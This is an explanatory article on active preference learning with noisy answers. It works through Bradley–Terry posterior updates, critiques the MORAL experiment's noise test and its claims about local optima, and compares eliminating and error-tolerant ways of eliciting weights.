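# Active preference learning with noisy answers: how errors affect learned trade-off weights, and when the learning settles too early

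## How a system learns trade-off weights by asking for comparisons

Active preference learning is a way for a computer system to learn what a person wants. The system shows the person two possible outcomes, asks which is better, revises its estimate of the person's preferences and uses the new estimate to choose the next pair. The method is called active because the system chooses its questions instead of drawing them at random. Researchers use it to train robots and language models, and to help engineers choose between designs.

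Comparisons are popular because the alternatives are hard for people. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that people cannot reliably put a number on how well a robot moved, and that even experts struggle to demonstrate a good movement on a robot with many joints. Comparing is quicker to do: the contractors who judged video clips for Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took three to five seconds per pair on average. But Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, note that an answer to an either-or question carries at most one bit of information. A system may need thousands of answers, so researchers are interested in how to choose good questions.

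People also get some answers wrong. If a system picks each question based on earlier answers, an early mistake affects which questions it asks later, so in principle it could do worse than a system that asks at random. Whether it does depends on how the system represents preferences, what kinds of mistakes the person makes, and where the next pair of outcomes comes from.

### Rewards, weights and the Pareto front

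*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) tests its learning algorithm on an agent that moves around a grid and can deliver packages, help people or clean tiles. The agent has only 50 moves, so doing more of one task means doing less of another. The reward vector $r$ lists how much of each task the agent completes in a run. Suppose run A delivers 5 packages, helps 1 person and cleans 2 tiles, so $r(A) = (5, 1, 2)$, and run B has $r(B) = (2, 3, 3)$. Run A delivers more packages, but run B helps more people and cleans more tiles, so neither is better on every count. A run with $(2, 1, 2)$ delivers fewer packages than A and does no better on the other tasks, so there is no reason to choose it. The Pareto front is the set of solutions that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another.

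Choosing between A and B takes a further ingredient, the trade-off weights $w$ (also called scalarization weights): one number per objective, which sets how much that objective counts. The combined reward is the weighted sum

$$w \cdot r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + w_3 r_3.$$

With $w = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, run A scores 3.6 and run B scores 2.4. With $w = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$, A scores 2.0 and B scores 2.8. Different weights select different points on the Pareto front, but a weighted sum cannot reach all of them. If the only available plans score $(5, 0)$, $(0, 5)$ and $(2, 2)$ on two objectives, no weights select $(2, 2)$, even though neither of the other plans scores higher on both objectives.

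All this assumes that the respondent (whoever answers the questions) has such weights in mind and can always choose. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, where the respondent may also call two outcomes incomparable, as someone torn between speed and safety might. In the more usual set-up, the respondent has hidden weights and must choose, and the system tries to recover those weights.

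### From one answer to new weights

To learn from an answer, the system needs a model of how weights produce answers. The most common one, according to Drago and colleagues, is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot r(A)}}{e^{w \cdot r(A)} + e^{w \cdot r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a respondent with weights $w$ prefers A to B. It depends only on the gap between the two combined rewards. The probability is one half when the gap is zero and approaches 0 or 1 as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. The model therefore already allows for some error, mostly on near-ties, the questions whose options are almost equally good for the respondent.

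Bayes' rule then turns answers into a posterior, the system's probability distribution over the weights after the answers so far:

$$P(w \mid q_1, \dots, q_n) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(q_i \mid w),$$

where $q_i$ is the $i$-th answer and $P(w)$ is the distribution before any questions. Each answer multiplies the probability of every candidate $w$ by the chance that a respondent with those weights would have answered that way. Afterwards the system rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

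As an example of one update, suppose there are only two candidates, a delivery-first respondent and a help-first respondent, and both are initially equally likely. The system shows runs A and B, and the respondent picks A.

| Candidate weights | Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance of picking A | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery-first (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.2 | 0.769 | 0.5 | 0.713 |
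| Help-first (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | −0.8 | 0.310 | 0.5 | 0.287 |

The last column comes from multiplying 0.769 and 0.310 by 0.5, which gives 0.384 and 0.155, and then dividing each product by the sum of the two. The average weights move from (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) to about (0.49, 0.31, 0.20), so an agent that trains on the average will deliver more and help less.

If the respondent was help-first and picked A by mistake, the calculation is the same, but the estimate moves the wrong way. Bıyık and Sadigh measure how close the estimate is to the true weights with the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine equals 1 when both point in the same direction. Only direction matters, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. In the example, the cosine starts at 0.90 for either respondent. An answer of A raises it to 0.97 if the respondent is delivery-first and lowers it to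 0.80 if the respondent is help-first.

The effect of a single answer depends on the scale of the rewards. If each package, person and tile is worth ten points instead of one, the gaps become 12 and −8, and the same answer cuts the probability of help-first from 50 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. The rescaling leaves each candidate's ranking of the two runs unchanged and only lowers the probability the model gives to a mistaken answer. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) observe in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that multiplying the rewards by an explicit factor, as some versions of the formula do, has the same effect as rescaling them. Peschl and colleagues rescale their learned rewards so that one query does not eliminate a large part of the posterior.

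Real systems approximate the continuum of candidate weights with a sample. Bıyık and Sadigh draw 1,000 weight vectors from the posterior and sum over them.

### The loop, and how the next question comes about

In each round, the system asks for a comparison, updates the posterior, and either retrains the policy (the rule by which the agent acts) or searches again for good solutions. This last step differs a good deal between fields.

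In the delivery world, the agent trains for a while on the current average weights, and the next pair comes from runs it made during that training. This is an on-policy query, meaning one built from outcomes that the system's current behaviour produces. Christiano and colleagues also compare clips of the agent's own behaviour, but their system acts, asks and fits the reward in parallel instead of in turn. It fits a neural network to the answers rather than a short list of weights. Some robot studies skip the retraining. In *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), the robot alternates between asking and updating, and searches for the next pair among all the movements it could physically make.

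Evolutionary optimization keeps a population of candidate designs instead of a policy, discarding the weaker ones and recombining the rest. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) runs such a search for 100 generations after each round of questions, steering it towards the region that the answers favour. The loop is the same, but the preference model is a decision tree with no weights.

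The query strategy is the rule for picking the next question. A random strategy draws any available pair with equal chance. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied volume removal to reward weights. This strategy picks the question expected to rule out the most probability mass over the weights. Information gain picks the question whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights most. Both strategies optimize only the next question. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) explains that planning the best whole sequence is computationally intractable (NP-hard), so in practice systems pick the best next question.

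### Random answers and patterned errors

Most experiments use a simulated respondent, a program that answers from weights the experimenter has fixed, because real respondents are slow and expensive and nobody knows their true weights. The experimenter can make the program fallible by adding random-answer noise, so that on every question it has the same probability $p$ of answering by coin toss instead of from its weights.

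A respondent who would otherwise always be right is wrong with probability $p/2$, because a coin toss lands on the right answer half the time. For this respondent, 30 per cent random answers means 15 per cent wrong answers. If the respondent already errs with probability $e$ on some question, the total becomes $(1-p)e + p/2$. Other experimenters flip the answer instead of randomising it. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) includes one simulated respondent that gives the opposite answer with probability 0.1, and matching its error rate with coin tosses would take $p = 0.2$. Noise levels from different papers can be compared only after checking which convention each uses.

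The learner's model of the respondent can include the same idea. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10 per cent chance that the respondent answers uniformly at random, which replaces the Bradley–Terry probability $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$ and keeps every prediction between 5 and 95 per cent. They do this because people still make some mistakes when the comparison is obvious, whereas under the original formula the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the options grows.

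Suppose a respondent answers by coin toss with probability $p$ and correctly otherwise. As long as $p$ is below 1, the right answer is still the more likely one on every question, so repeating the question enough times will reveal it. Repetition may not correct patterned errors, which depend on the question, the respondent or the moment. For example, a person who consistently overlooks a half-hidden object will usually answer wrongly when that object matters, and asking again makes the system more confident in the wrong answer.

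Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish uniform from patterned noise using a function $N(A, B)$, the probability that the respondent flips the correct answer to a given pair. Noise is uniform if $N$ is constant and patterned if it varies between pairs, for instance rising when two clips look alike. They trained simulated walking and running robots under uniform noise and several kinds of patterned noise, using a method designed to filter out uniform errors. When 10 per cent of answers were wrong, the robots' final scores were lower under patterned than under uniform noise in 83 per cent of the comparisons.

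Patterned errors can do either more or less damage than uniform ones. With 30 per cent of answers wrong, one robot averaged 182 points when the errors all fell on pairs that the learned reward rated almost equal, compared with 473 when they were uniform. Another robot did better with the patterned errors, averaging 498 points compared with 363. These averages come from five runs with a wide spread, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Li and colleagues suggest that one reason patterned errors can be less harmful is that clips that look alike tend to earn similar rewards, in which case mixing them up does little damage.

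Work on language models has begun to take the same approach. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) keeps the Bradley–Terry model for the underlying judgement and adds a chance that the preference flips afterwards. This chance depends on the content of the two responses.

### Three meanings of "settling on a local optimum"

A local optimum is a solution that is better than all nearby solutions but not the best overall. In preference learning research, the term refers to three different failures, each with its own remedy.

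The posterior can concentrate on the wrong weights. Peschl and colleagues seem to mean this when they ask whether noisy answers make their algorithm more prone to "locally optimal scalarization weights". The wording is a little loose. Sadigh and colleagues, for example, use a log-concave distribution over the weights, which has a single peak, so the system can't get stuck on a lower one. If the system learns the wrong weights, the peak itself is in the wrong place, because either the answers or the model of the respondent was wrong.

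Even with truthful answers, a system can settle too early if its policy or population stops producing the outcomes that would reveal better weights. Suppose the delivery agent comes to put almost no weight on cleaning, and after retraining it cleans nothing. Every on-policy query now compares two runs with zero clean tiles. The third entry of $r(A) - r(B)$ is zero, so the cleaning weight drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula and the respondent has no way to indicate that cleaning matters. This is premature convergence, in which the system settles on weights or solutions while better ones that further questions could have revealed remain untried. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge the risk and reward their agent for keeping some randomness in its behaviour. Quadt and colleagues face it too, because their population ends up entirely inside the region that currently looks best. They keep a separate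 archive of solutions from the whole Pareto front, partly so that later questions can still reach outside that region.

The search for the next question may also get stuck. Bıyık and Sadigh describe choosing questions with a quasi-Newton method, which starts from one pair of trajectories and adjusts it until no small change improves the score. The search may stop at what Bıyık, Palan and colleagues call "locally optimal queries", even though a better question exists. For their own experiments, Bıyık and Sadigh instead sampled 500,000 pairs in advance and picked from those, which avoids the local search but can miss a good pair outside the sample. The immediate result of either failure is a less useful question. The posterior may still be centred on the right weights, and the next search can start somewhere else.

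## The MORAL experiment with randomly corrupted answers

Wrong answers could be damaging in MORAL (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning) because it chooses its own queries and builds them from the behaviour of an agent that earlier answers have already shaped. To test this, Peschl and colleagues replaced up to 30 per cent of a simulated respondent's answers with random ones. Even with these errors, the agent ended up slightly closer to its target than an agent trained with random queries and error-free answers. They concluded that active selection had not made the algorithm more prone to settling on locally optimal weights, at least "in this case".

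The conclusion is narrower than it first looks, and judging it requires details of the algorithm and the tests. Peschl's master's thesis, *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (2021), is an earlier and fuller account of the same work and gives many of those details.

### How MORAL learns

The delivery world is a 16-by-16 grid with 12 packages to deliver, 12 people to help, 12 tiles to clean and eight vases that break if the agent steps on them. A reward of one point per delivered package is easy to write down. Peschl and colleagues designed MORAL for cases where the other rewards are harder to write down, so the system first learns those from demonstrations.

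This first stage uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. A neural network called the discriminator learns to tell a demonstrator's moves from those of an imitating agent, while the imitator learns to pass for the demonstrator. The discriminator assigns a score $f(s,a)$ to each move $a$ in situation $s$ and estimates the chance that the move came from the demonstrator as

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

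where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the imitator's probability of making that move. To be right about moves that the demonstrator makes more often than the imitator, the discriminator has to score them highly, so $f$ can serve as a reward. Peschl and colleagues used two demonstrators, with 1,000 runs from each. Both were trained agents. One had earned a point for every person helped, the other a point for every tile cleaned, and both had lost a point for every broken vase.

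The reward vector therefore has one hand-written entry and two learned ones. The second stage keeps all three fixed and learns their weights. It starts from a uniform distribution over all weight vectors with no negative entries and a length of at most 1, so the three objectives have equal weight on average.

The agent trains for a while on the average weights, using a standard reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimization. At every training update, the system draws a pair of the agent's recent runs and scores it by volume removal:

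$$\min\big\{\, \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(A \succ B \mid w)],\ \ \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(B \succ A \mid w)] \,\big\}.$$

The averages are over the current posterior. The first term is the share of probability mass that the answer "A" would remove, and the second is the share that "B" would remove. The score is the smaller of the two, so a pair scores high only if either answer would remove a large share. The rule also tends to pick near-ties, which is a known fault. At each query, the system asks about the highest-scoring pair since the previous query, updates the posterior and trains the agent on the new average. With 25 queries over 8 million training steps, it asks once every 320,000 steps.

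The system draws pairs from the agent's own runs because searching all possible pairs is intractable when the environment's dynamics are unknown, and training produces plenty of runs anyway. This limits the queries to things the agent currently does.

The first stage learns rewards on arbitrary scales, so the system divides each reward by the average total that the corresponding imitator collects in a run. A specialist then earns about 1 per run. If the respondent prefers a helping specialist's full run to a cleaning specialist's, the odds of "only helping counts" against "only cleaning counts" rise by a factor of about 2.7. If specialists earned 7 points per run instead, the factor would be about 1,100.

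Normalization also builds in some tolerance of random answers, because it limits how reliable a respondent can be under the Bradley–Terry model. No weight can exceed 1, and a specialist earns about 1. Even if a respondent cares only about helping, the model therefore gives only a 73 per cent chance that this person prefers a specialist's run to a run with no helping at all. A respondent who errs 15 per cent of the time on such a lopsided question is more reliable than the model predicts.

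### A respondent with a target ratio

The simulated respondent in the delivery world has no weights. It has a target ratio, such as three packages for every person helped and every tile cleaned, and it prefers whichever run comes closer. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(\bar r \,\|\, m) = \sum_i \bar r_i \log \frac{\bar r_i}{m_i},$$

where $\bar r$ is the run's counts divided by their total and $m$ is the target as shares. It equals zero for a perfect match. With a target of 3:1:1, a run with 5 packages, 1 person and 2 tiles has a divergence of 0.02, and a run with 2 packages, 3 people and 3 tiles has 0.25, so the respondent picks the first.

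After training, Peschl and colleagues used the same formula to compare the agent's average counts with the target, and called the divergence the preference deviation. They trained agents for every combination of 1, 2 and 3 over the three objectives, which gives 25 distinct ratios, and averaged the results. With 25 queries, most agents came close to their targets. One agent with a target of 1:2:3 helped about 3 people, delivered 5 packages and cleaned 7 tiles, a deviation of 0.004.

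An agent that ignored every answer and always did equal amounts of the three tasks would have an average deviation of about 0.066 over these combinations. Peschl reports an average deviation of about 0.045 after 50 random queries with faultless answers, which is only about a third lower.

### More queries, then worse answers

Active queries did much better than random ones. Increasing their number from 5 to 10 halved the deviation, and increasing it from 25 to 50 reduced it a little further. Adding more random queries helped less, and Peschl and colleagues report that 50 did worse than 25.

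That last result may be a bump in a noisy curve, since the thesis describes the overall trend for random queries as downward. With very few queries, active selection also did worse than random selection. Peschl suggests that training on the average weights causes this. If the right weights are equal, the first informative question cuts away one side of the distribution and pushes the average off centre, and it takes several more questions to cut away the other sides. A random question cuts away less, so the average moves less. Informative questions can therefore make a system perform worse for a while, even when every answer is right.

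The researchers fixed the number of queries at 50 and had the respondent answer at random with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Half of the random answers are right by chance, so about 2.5 answers are wrong at 0.1 and 7.5 at 0.3. The deviation rose sharply between no noise and 0.1 and more slowly after that. At 0.3 it was still slightly lower than with 50 randomly chosen queries and no noise.

According to the thesis, after more than ten queries, noise-free active queries had less than half the deviation of random ones, which would put them below roughly 0.023. With noise of 0.3, the deviation of active queries was a little under 0.045. So 7.5 wrong answers out of 50 roughly doubled the deviation and undid around half of the improvement from 50 correct answers. Active queries with noise still did better than random ones, but random queries were a weak baseline.

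It is unclear why the first 2.5 wrong answers do so much damage. Peschl conjectures that contradictory answers drive the posterior into a local optimum. A simpler reason may be that small differences in the average weights can lead to substantially different best policies, as the thesis's appendix notes. An agent with 50 moves that values helping slightly more than cleaning may spend most of them helping, and a slight error in the weights toward cleaning could make it mostly clean instead. The deviation measures what the agent does, so it can increase sharply even when the weights have barely changed.

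An easier test used a burning warehouse, where the agent should rescue lost workers first and then spend its remaining time at a goal tile. With 25 queries and the same noise of up to 0.3, average performance over three training runs did not differ significantly from the noiseless case, though the runs varied more. Active and random queries also performed about equally well in this test until Peschl multiplied one reward by ten, which lowered performance more with random queries.

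In a further test, the respondent deliberately gave wrong answers, always preferring the run that broke more vases, for 25 queries in a row. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. The test used only the two rewards learned from demonstrators, both of whom had avoided vases. The weights can only shift the balance between those rewards, so no choice of weights could favor breaking vases. This protection no longer holds when the hand-written delivery reward is included, because that reward ignores vases. The test is good evidence that fixed rewards limit the harm a bad respondent can do, but it provides little evidence about whether the system finds the right balance between objectives that the weights do control.

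### Why wrong answers cannot create a second peak

Peschl and colleagues attribute the risk of locally optimal weights to the log-concavity of the likelihood, which they say makes the entropy of the posterior fall constantly. A short calculation shows that they have the link between log-concavity and local optima backwards.

Take the runs in the queries as fixed, and let $d_i$ be the reward vector of the run that the respondent chose in query $i$ minus that of the run it rejected. The log-posterior is

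$$\log P(w \mid \text{answers}) = \text{const} + \log P(w) - \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot d_i}\right).$$

Now move $w$ in any direction $u$ and look at how the curve bends. The second derivative of the sum's contribution is

$$-\sum_i \sigma_i (1 - \sigma_i)\,(u \cdot d_i)^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $i$. This is never positive. The starting distribution doesn't change that, because it is flat over a region without dents or holes. So the log-posterior is concave: it has one peak, or one flat top, and anyone who climbs from any starting point reaches it.

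A wrong answer replaces $d_i$ with $-d_i$. The square in the formula removes the sign, so the curve still bends downwards everywhere. Wrong answers can move the peak far from where it should be, but no combination of right and wrong answers can give the curve a second peak.

MORAL's code departs slightly from this model. When sampling from the posterior, Peschl replaces the Bradley–Terry probability with $\min(1, e^{w \cdot d})$. The logarithm of this function is also concave, and its peak is always at $w = 0$, which gives the sampler a safe starting point. Wrong answers therefore don't move the peak, but they change how quickly the probability falls off in each direction. This shifts the average, which the agent trains on.

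Concavity depends on the model of the respondent, and some models built to tolerate mistakes can produce a posterior with several peaks. The model of Christiano and colleagues, which puts a floor of 0.05 under every probability, is one example. Suppose one answer strongly implies that the weight on helping is above 0.7 and another strongly implies that it is below 0.3. The concave model favours values in between, where both answers are somewhat wrong. The model with a floor treats one of the two answers as a probable mistake. It gives values above 0.7 or below 0.3 a likelihood of about $0.95 \times 0.05$, but values in the middle only $0.05 \times 0.05$. The posterior then has two peaks, and a method that climbs to the nearest peak can end up at the wrong one.

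Each answer should lower the entropy on average, but a contradictory answer can raise it. In the earlier example, the two candidates, delivery-first and help-first, had probabilities of 0.713 and 0.287 after the respondent picked run A. If the system repeats the question and the respondent picks run B, the probabilities become 0.454 and 0.546, which leaves about as much uncertainty as at the start.

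Peschl raises a more practical concern, that several early answers about the same pair can make some weights so improbable that the sampler never visits them. But MORAL redoes the sampling after each query using all the answers so far, so the sampler can return to a neglected region if later answers support it, though it may keep missing that region if those answers never arrive.

### How the agent can stop learning about an objective

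The calculation above treated the runs as fixed, but in MORAL they change with the learned weights. The average weights determine how the agent behaves, its behaviour determines which pairs of runs can be compared, and the answers about those pairs determine the next weights. A loop like this can settle on any of several sets of weights, even though the posterior has a single peak at every step.

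The agent that stops cleaning, from the earlier example, can end up at such a resting point. Suppose the right balance includes a fair amount of cleaning, but a few early mistakes have brought the average weights to (0.6, 0.5, 0.1), and the agent no longer cleans. The two runs in each query then score the same on cleaning. For any two candidates that differ only in the cleaning weight, each answer multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so their ratio stays where the early mistakes left it, even after a thousand perfect answers. The system's uncertainty about the balance between delivering and helping becomes very small, which may look like convergence.

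But the cleaning weight has to fall first. An objective that no answer has affected keeps its starting weight, which is as large as the others, so the agent has a reason to pursue it. Wrong answers are dangerous early in training, when the agent does a bit of everything and the answers affect every weight, because they can remove the behaviour that would have exposed the mistake. If the agent occasionally cleans a tile by accident, active selection by volume removal can pick out the rare run in which it did, which a random draw would usually miss, but it can't help if the agent never makes such a run.

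When rewards are learned, two runs that clean no tiles also get slightly different cleaning rewards, because the neural network gives every move some score. That could make matters worse, since the respondent's choice between them has nothing to do with cleaning, but the system still uses it as weak evidence about the cleaning weight.

Peschl and colleagues write that MORAL reduces the risk of local optima but doesn't eliminate it, and they expect it to do worse where rewards are sparser. Their bonus for random behaviour was enough in the delivery world, but that world is a mild test of premature convergence because its 36 useful objects are spread over only 256 cells, and an agent that wanders a little will run into all of them.

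In the same paper, the researchers also trained agents with the method of Christiano and colleagues, which learns one reward from comparisons alone. They gave it 5,000 answers that took broken vases into account, but the method failed to learn to avoid vases for two of the three target ratios. They suspect that runs with fewer broken vases seldom came up in the queries. If so, the zero-difference problem occurred in the delivery world itself, with no noise in the answers.

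### Testing the conclusion

The noise test compares active selection with random selection, and both draw from the agent's current runs. The comparison therefore shows which method uses that pool better, but not whether the pool has stopped containing useful pairs, because both methods would then suffer. The test lacks a control with queries from another source, such as a second agent used only to produce informative pairs. Peschl proposes this as future work.

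The researchers also didn't test random selection with noisy answers, so the experiment can't show whether active selection makes a system more sensitive to mistakes. That would require comparing how much noise hurts each strategy. The results do support the claim that, on average in this environment, active selection with noise did no worse than random selection without it. But active selection could still lose more from each mistake and stay ahead because it performed better without noise. The baseline was also lenient, since 50 random queries had done worse than 25.

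There is also some doubt about what went wrong with the random queries. Peschl and colleagues conjecture that they push the system towards local optima, because exploratory runs seldom get picked. The individual training runs in the thesis's appendix suggest instead that the system learned little. With random queries, agents with quite different targets ended up with similar mixes of the three tasks. Peschl attributes this to the answers removing too little probability mass, so that the agents mostly followed the starting weights. The average of 0.045, against 0.066 for ignoring the answers, fits that explanation well. If the system barely learned anything, it did not settle too early on the wrong weights, so beating it is weak evidence that a method avoids that failure.

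An average over 25 ratios hides the failure, because a deviation of 0.04 could mean that every agent was slightly off, or that most were fine and a few had dropped an objective. To distinguish the two, one could run the loop several times for the same target from different starting weights and check whether the resulting agents match.

The experiment is harder to interpret because the simulated respondent doesn't answer from weights. Suppose the target is equal amounts of everything. While the agent delivers too much, the respondent prefers a run with (5, 4, 3) to one with (6, 3, 3), which implies that helping counts for more than delivering. Later, when the agent helps too much, the respondent prefers (4, 5, 3) to (3, 6, 3), which implies the reverse. Both answers are right by the respondent's own rule, but no weights make both of them more likely than not. MORAL's model is therefore misspecified,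 meaning that no setting of its parameters can match the respondent, and some answers look like errors even without added noise.

More strangely, the same respondent prefers a run with (1, 1, 1) to one with (5, 5, 4), although the second does more of everything, because the first matches the ratio exactly. Every permissible weight vector predicts the opposite. Volume removal would hardly ever select this pair, because almost all the candidates agree on the answer and one of the two terms in the score is therefore close to zero. Random selection does not exclude such pairs. Some of the advantage of active queries in the delivery world may therefore come from avoiding them, and that part might not carry over to a person who simply likes more of each good thing. Nobody has measured how often such pairs came up.

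Finally, the error rate was the same on every question. Peschl and colleagues call random noise "only an approximation of human error". In this test, the simplification meant that the agent's behaviour couldn't affect how often the respondent erred. But if people make more mistakes when two runs look alike, an agent whose behaviour has narrowed will get worse answers as well as less informative questions.

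### Later work on queries from the agent's own behaviour

Multi-objective research since then has mostly gone in other directions. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the respondent compares two runs under a stated weight vector, and the system learns the rewards. Because the weights are given, wrong answers distort the learned rewards rather than the weights. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies active querying to language models that serve several objectives.

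Researchers have paid more attention to where queries should come from in work with a single learned reward. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that on-policy queries are better. Their method, QPA, takes queries from the agent's most recent runs. On simulated locomotion tasks, performance fell when they drew 20 or 50 per cent of the queries from the agent's whole history instead. Their explanation is that an answer about situations the agent no longer visits does little to improve its current behaviour, even if it makes the learned reward more accurate overall.

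This is evidence against simply adding off-policy queries to MORAL. But the agent's history contains only its own earlier attempts, many of them clumsy, so the result is much weaker evidence against deliberately generating new runs than against reusing old ones.

*OPRIDE* (2026) addresses the problem of irrelevant queries differently. It picks queries from a fixed dataset to learn about the best policy instead of the whole reward function. The dataset doesn't shrink when the agent's behaviour narrows, but it can't grow either. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) add randomized exploration to the learning process and choose informative comparisons from batches of runs. They prove bounds on how much the agent loses while learning and on the quality of its final policy, assuming that the underlying reinforcement learning steps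 work. MORAL has no such guarantee for its loop.

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) comes closest to providing the missing control. It trains three agents at once. One simply maximizes the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for visiting places that reveal which agent they are, as long as their return stays within 90 per cent of the first agent's. Queries compare runs from all three. In one navigation example, PB² and QPA began with the same four answers and learned similar rewards, which favoured the wrong corner of the map. After 20 answers, QPA was still in that corner, while PB² had reached the right region. QPA had converged prematurely with on-policy queries and a simulated respondent, and using a wider pool of runs fixed the problem.

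The averages are more mixed than this one example. In a maze task, PB² scored 146 and QPA 111 with 20 queries, but with 8 queries QPA led 31 to 19. In the navigation task, PB² was clearly ahead with 4 queries and slightly behind with 10. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and the results varied widely between runs.

Driss and colleagues also tested errors that depend on the question. Their respondent answers at random whenever the returns of two runs are within a set percentage of each other, and correctly otherwise. With no errors, PB² and QPA performed about equally on the locomotion tasks. With a threshold of 10 per cent, PB² reached a return of about 750 on a walking task and QPA about 400. The researchers attribute the gap to PB² comparing runs that are easier to tell apart, whereas a single agent's runs resemble each other, so more of its queries fall within the threshold.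 Their systems learn a neural-network reward rather than a short list of weights, so the size of the effect may not transfer to MORAL. But in MORAL too, an agent that has settled into one way of behaving would probably generate more of the questions that this respondent answers at random.

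## What one wrong answer does: methods that eliminate and methods that allow for error

MORAL never rules out any weights, so later answers can make up for a wrong one. Many other systems delete all weights that contradict an answer. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, call this the dominant approach to learning weights for problems such as route planning. The elimination continues until all the remaining weights lead to the same solution. This approach needs few questions, but it assumes that every answer is right.

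### One weight and one mistake

Suppose a system is learning a single weight between 0 and 1 whose true value is 0.9. Each question asks whether the weight is above some threshold. In practice, the system would show two outcomes that are equally good for someone whose weight is exactly at the threshold. The first question is whether the weight is above 0.5, and the respondent wrongly answers no.

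An eliminating system deletes everything above 0.5, then keeps halving what is left by asking about 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on. The respondent correctly answers "above" every time, so the estimate rises towards 0.5 but can never pass it. After ten correct answers, the remaining interval is only about 0.0005 wide, but the estimate is off by 0.4.

The system also gets no warning, because it only asks about thresholds inside the remaining interval and so never receives an answer that contradicts an earlier one. Defresne and colleagues point out that inconsistent answers leave an eliminating system with no possible weights, which would at least reveal an error. With random thresholds, the system would sooner or later ask about 0.7, get the answer "above" and end up with an empty set. With active questions, the only clue is that all the answers point the same way.

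A Bayesian system that assumes a 10 per cent error rate can recover from a wrong answer. Each half of the range starts with a probability of 0.5. If the answer is "below", the system multiplies the lower half's probability by 0.9 and the upper half's by 0.1, which gives 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.90 and 0.10 after rescaling.

The system then asks at the median, the threshold with half of the probability on either side. The lower half of the range holds 0.90 of the probability, spread evenly over a width of 0.5, so the median is at 0.5 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.278. The respondent correctly answers "above", which multiplies the probability above the threshold by 0.9 and the probability below it by 0.1. Rescaling divides by the new total, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so everything above the threshold becomes 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable as before. The same factor applies to the upper half of the range as long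 as the median stays below 0.5.

| Question | Threshold | Answer | Probability that the weight is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | below (wrong) | 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.278 | above | 0.10 × 1.8 = 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.401 | above | 0.18 × 1.8 = 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.470 | above | 0.324 × 1.8 = 0.58 |

After three more correct answers, at thresholds of 0.571, 0.762 and 0.868, the system gives a 90 per cent probability that the weight is above 0.868. If the first answer had been right, the system would have reached about the same point after three questions instead of seven. Repeating the first question would have corrected the error faster, but the system can't identify which answer was wrong. One correct answer to the repeated question would have made the two halves equally likely again, and a second would have raised the probability of the upper half to 0.90.

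### When the recovery fails

The number of correct answers needed to recover from a wrong one depends on the assumed error rate. If the system assumes 1 per cent, the wrong answer cuts the probability of the upper half to 0.01. Each correct answer then multiplies it by 1.98, so it takes six to get past one half. With an assumed rate of 0.1 per cent, it takes nine. A system can recover from one isolated mistake even if its assumed rate is far too low, as long as that rate isn't zero.

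It may not survive mistakes that keep coming. When the system asks at the median and assumes an error rate of $\varepsilon$, a right answer multiplies the probability density at the true weight by $2(1-\varepsilon)$ and a wrong one multiplies it by $2\varepsilon$. If the respondent's actual error rate is $p$, the logarithm of that density changes on average by

$$(1-p)\log\big(2(1-\varepsilon)\big) + p\log(2\varepsilon)$$

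per question. With an assumed rate of 1 per cent, a wrong answer divides the density by 50, and it takes almost six right answers to make up for that. If more than about 15 per cent of the answers are wrong, the density at the true weight shrinks in the long run, even though most answers are right. An assumed rate of 10 per cent moves this limit to about 27 per cent, and an assumed rate of 30 per cent moves it to about 40 per cent. Assuming too many errors slows the learning down, because a right answer then multiplies the density by only 1.4, but that is usually a better problem to have.

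All of this assumes that errors are fresh, meaning that each answer has its own chance of being wrong, even when the system repeats a question. An error is persistent if repeating the question brings the same wrong answer, as with the person who keeps overlooking a half-hidden object. If the respondent wrongly answers "below" to the 0.5 question three times, the odds against the upper half are 9 to 1 after the first answer, 81 to 1 after the second and 729 to 1 after the third. The system would then need 11 correct answers at lower thresholds to raise the upper half's probability above 0.5.

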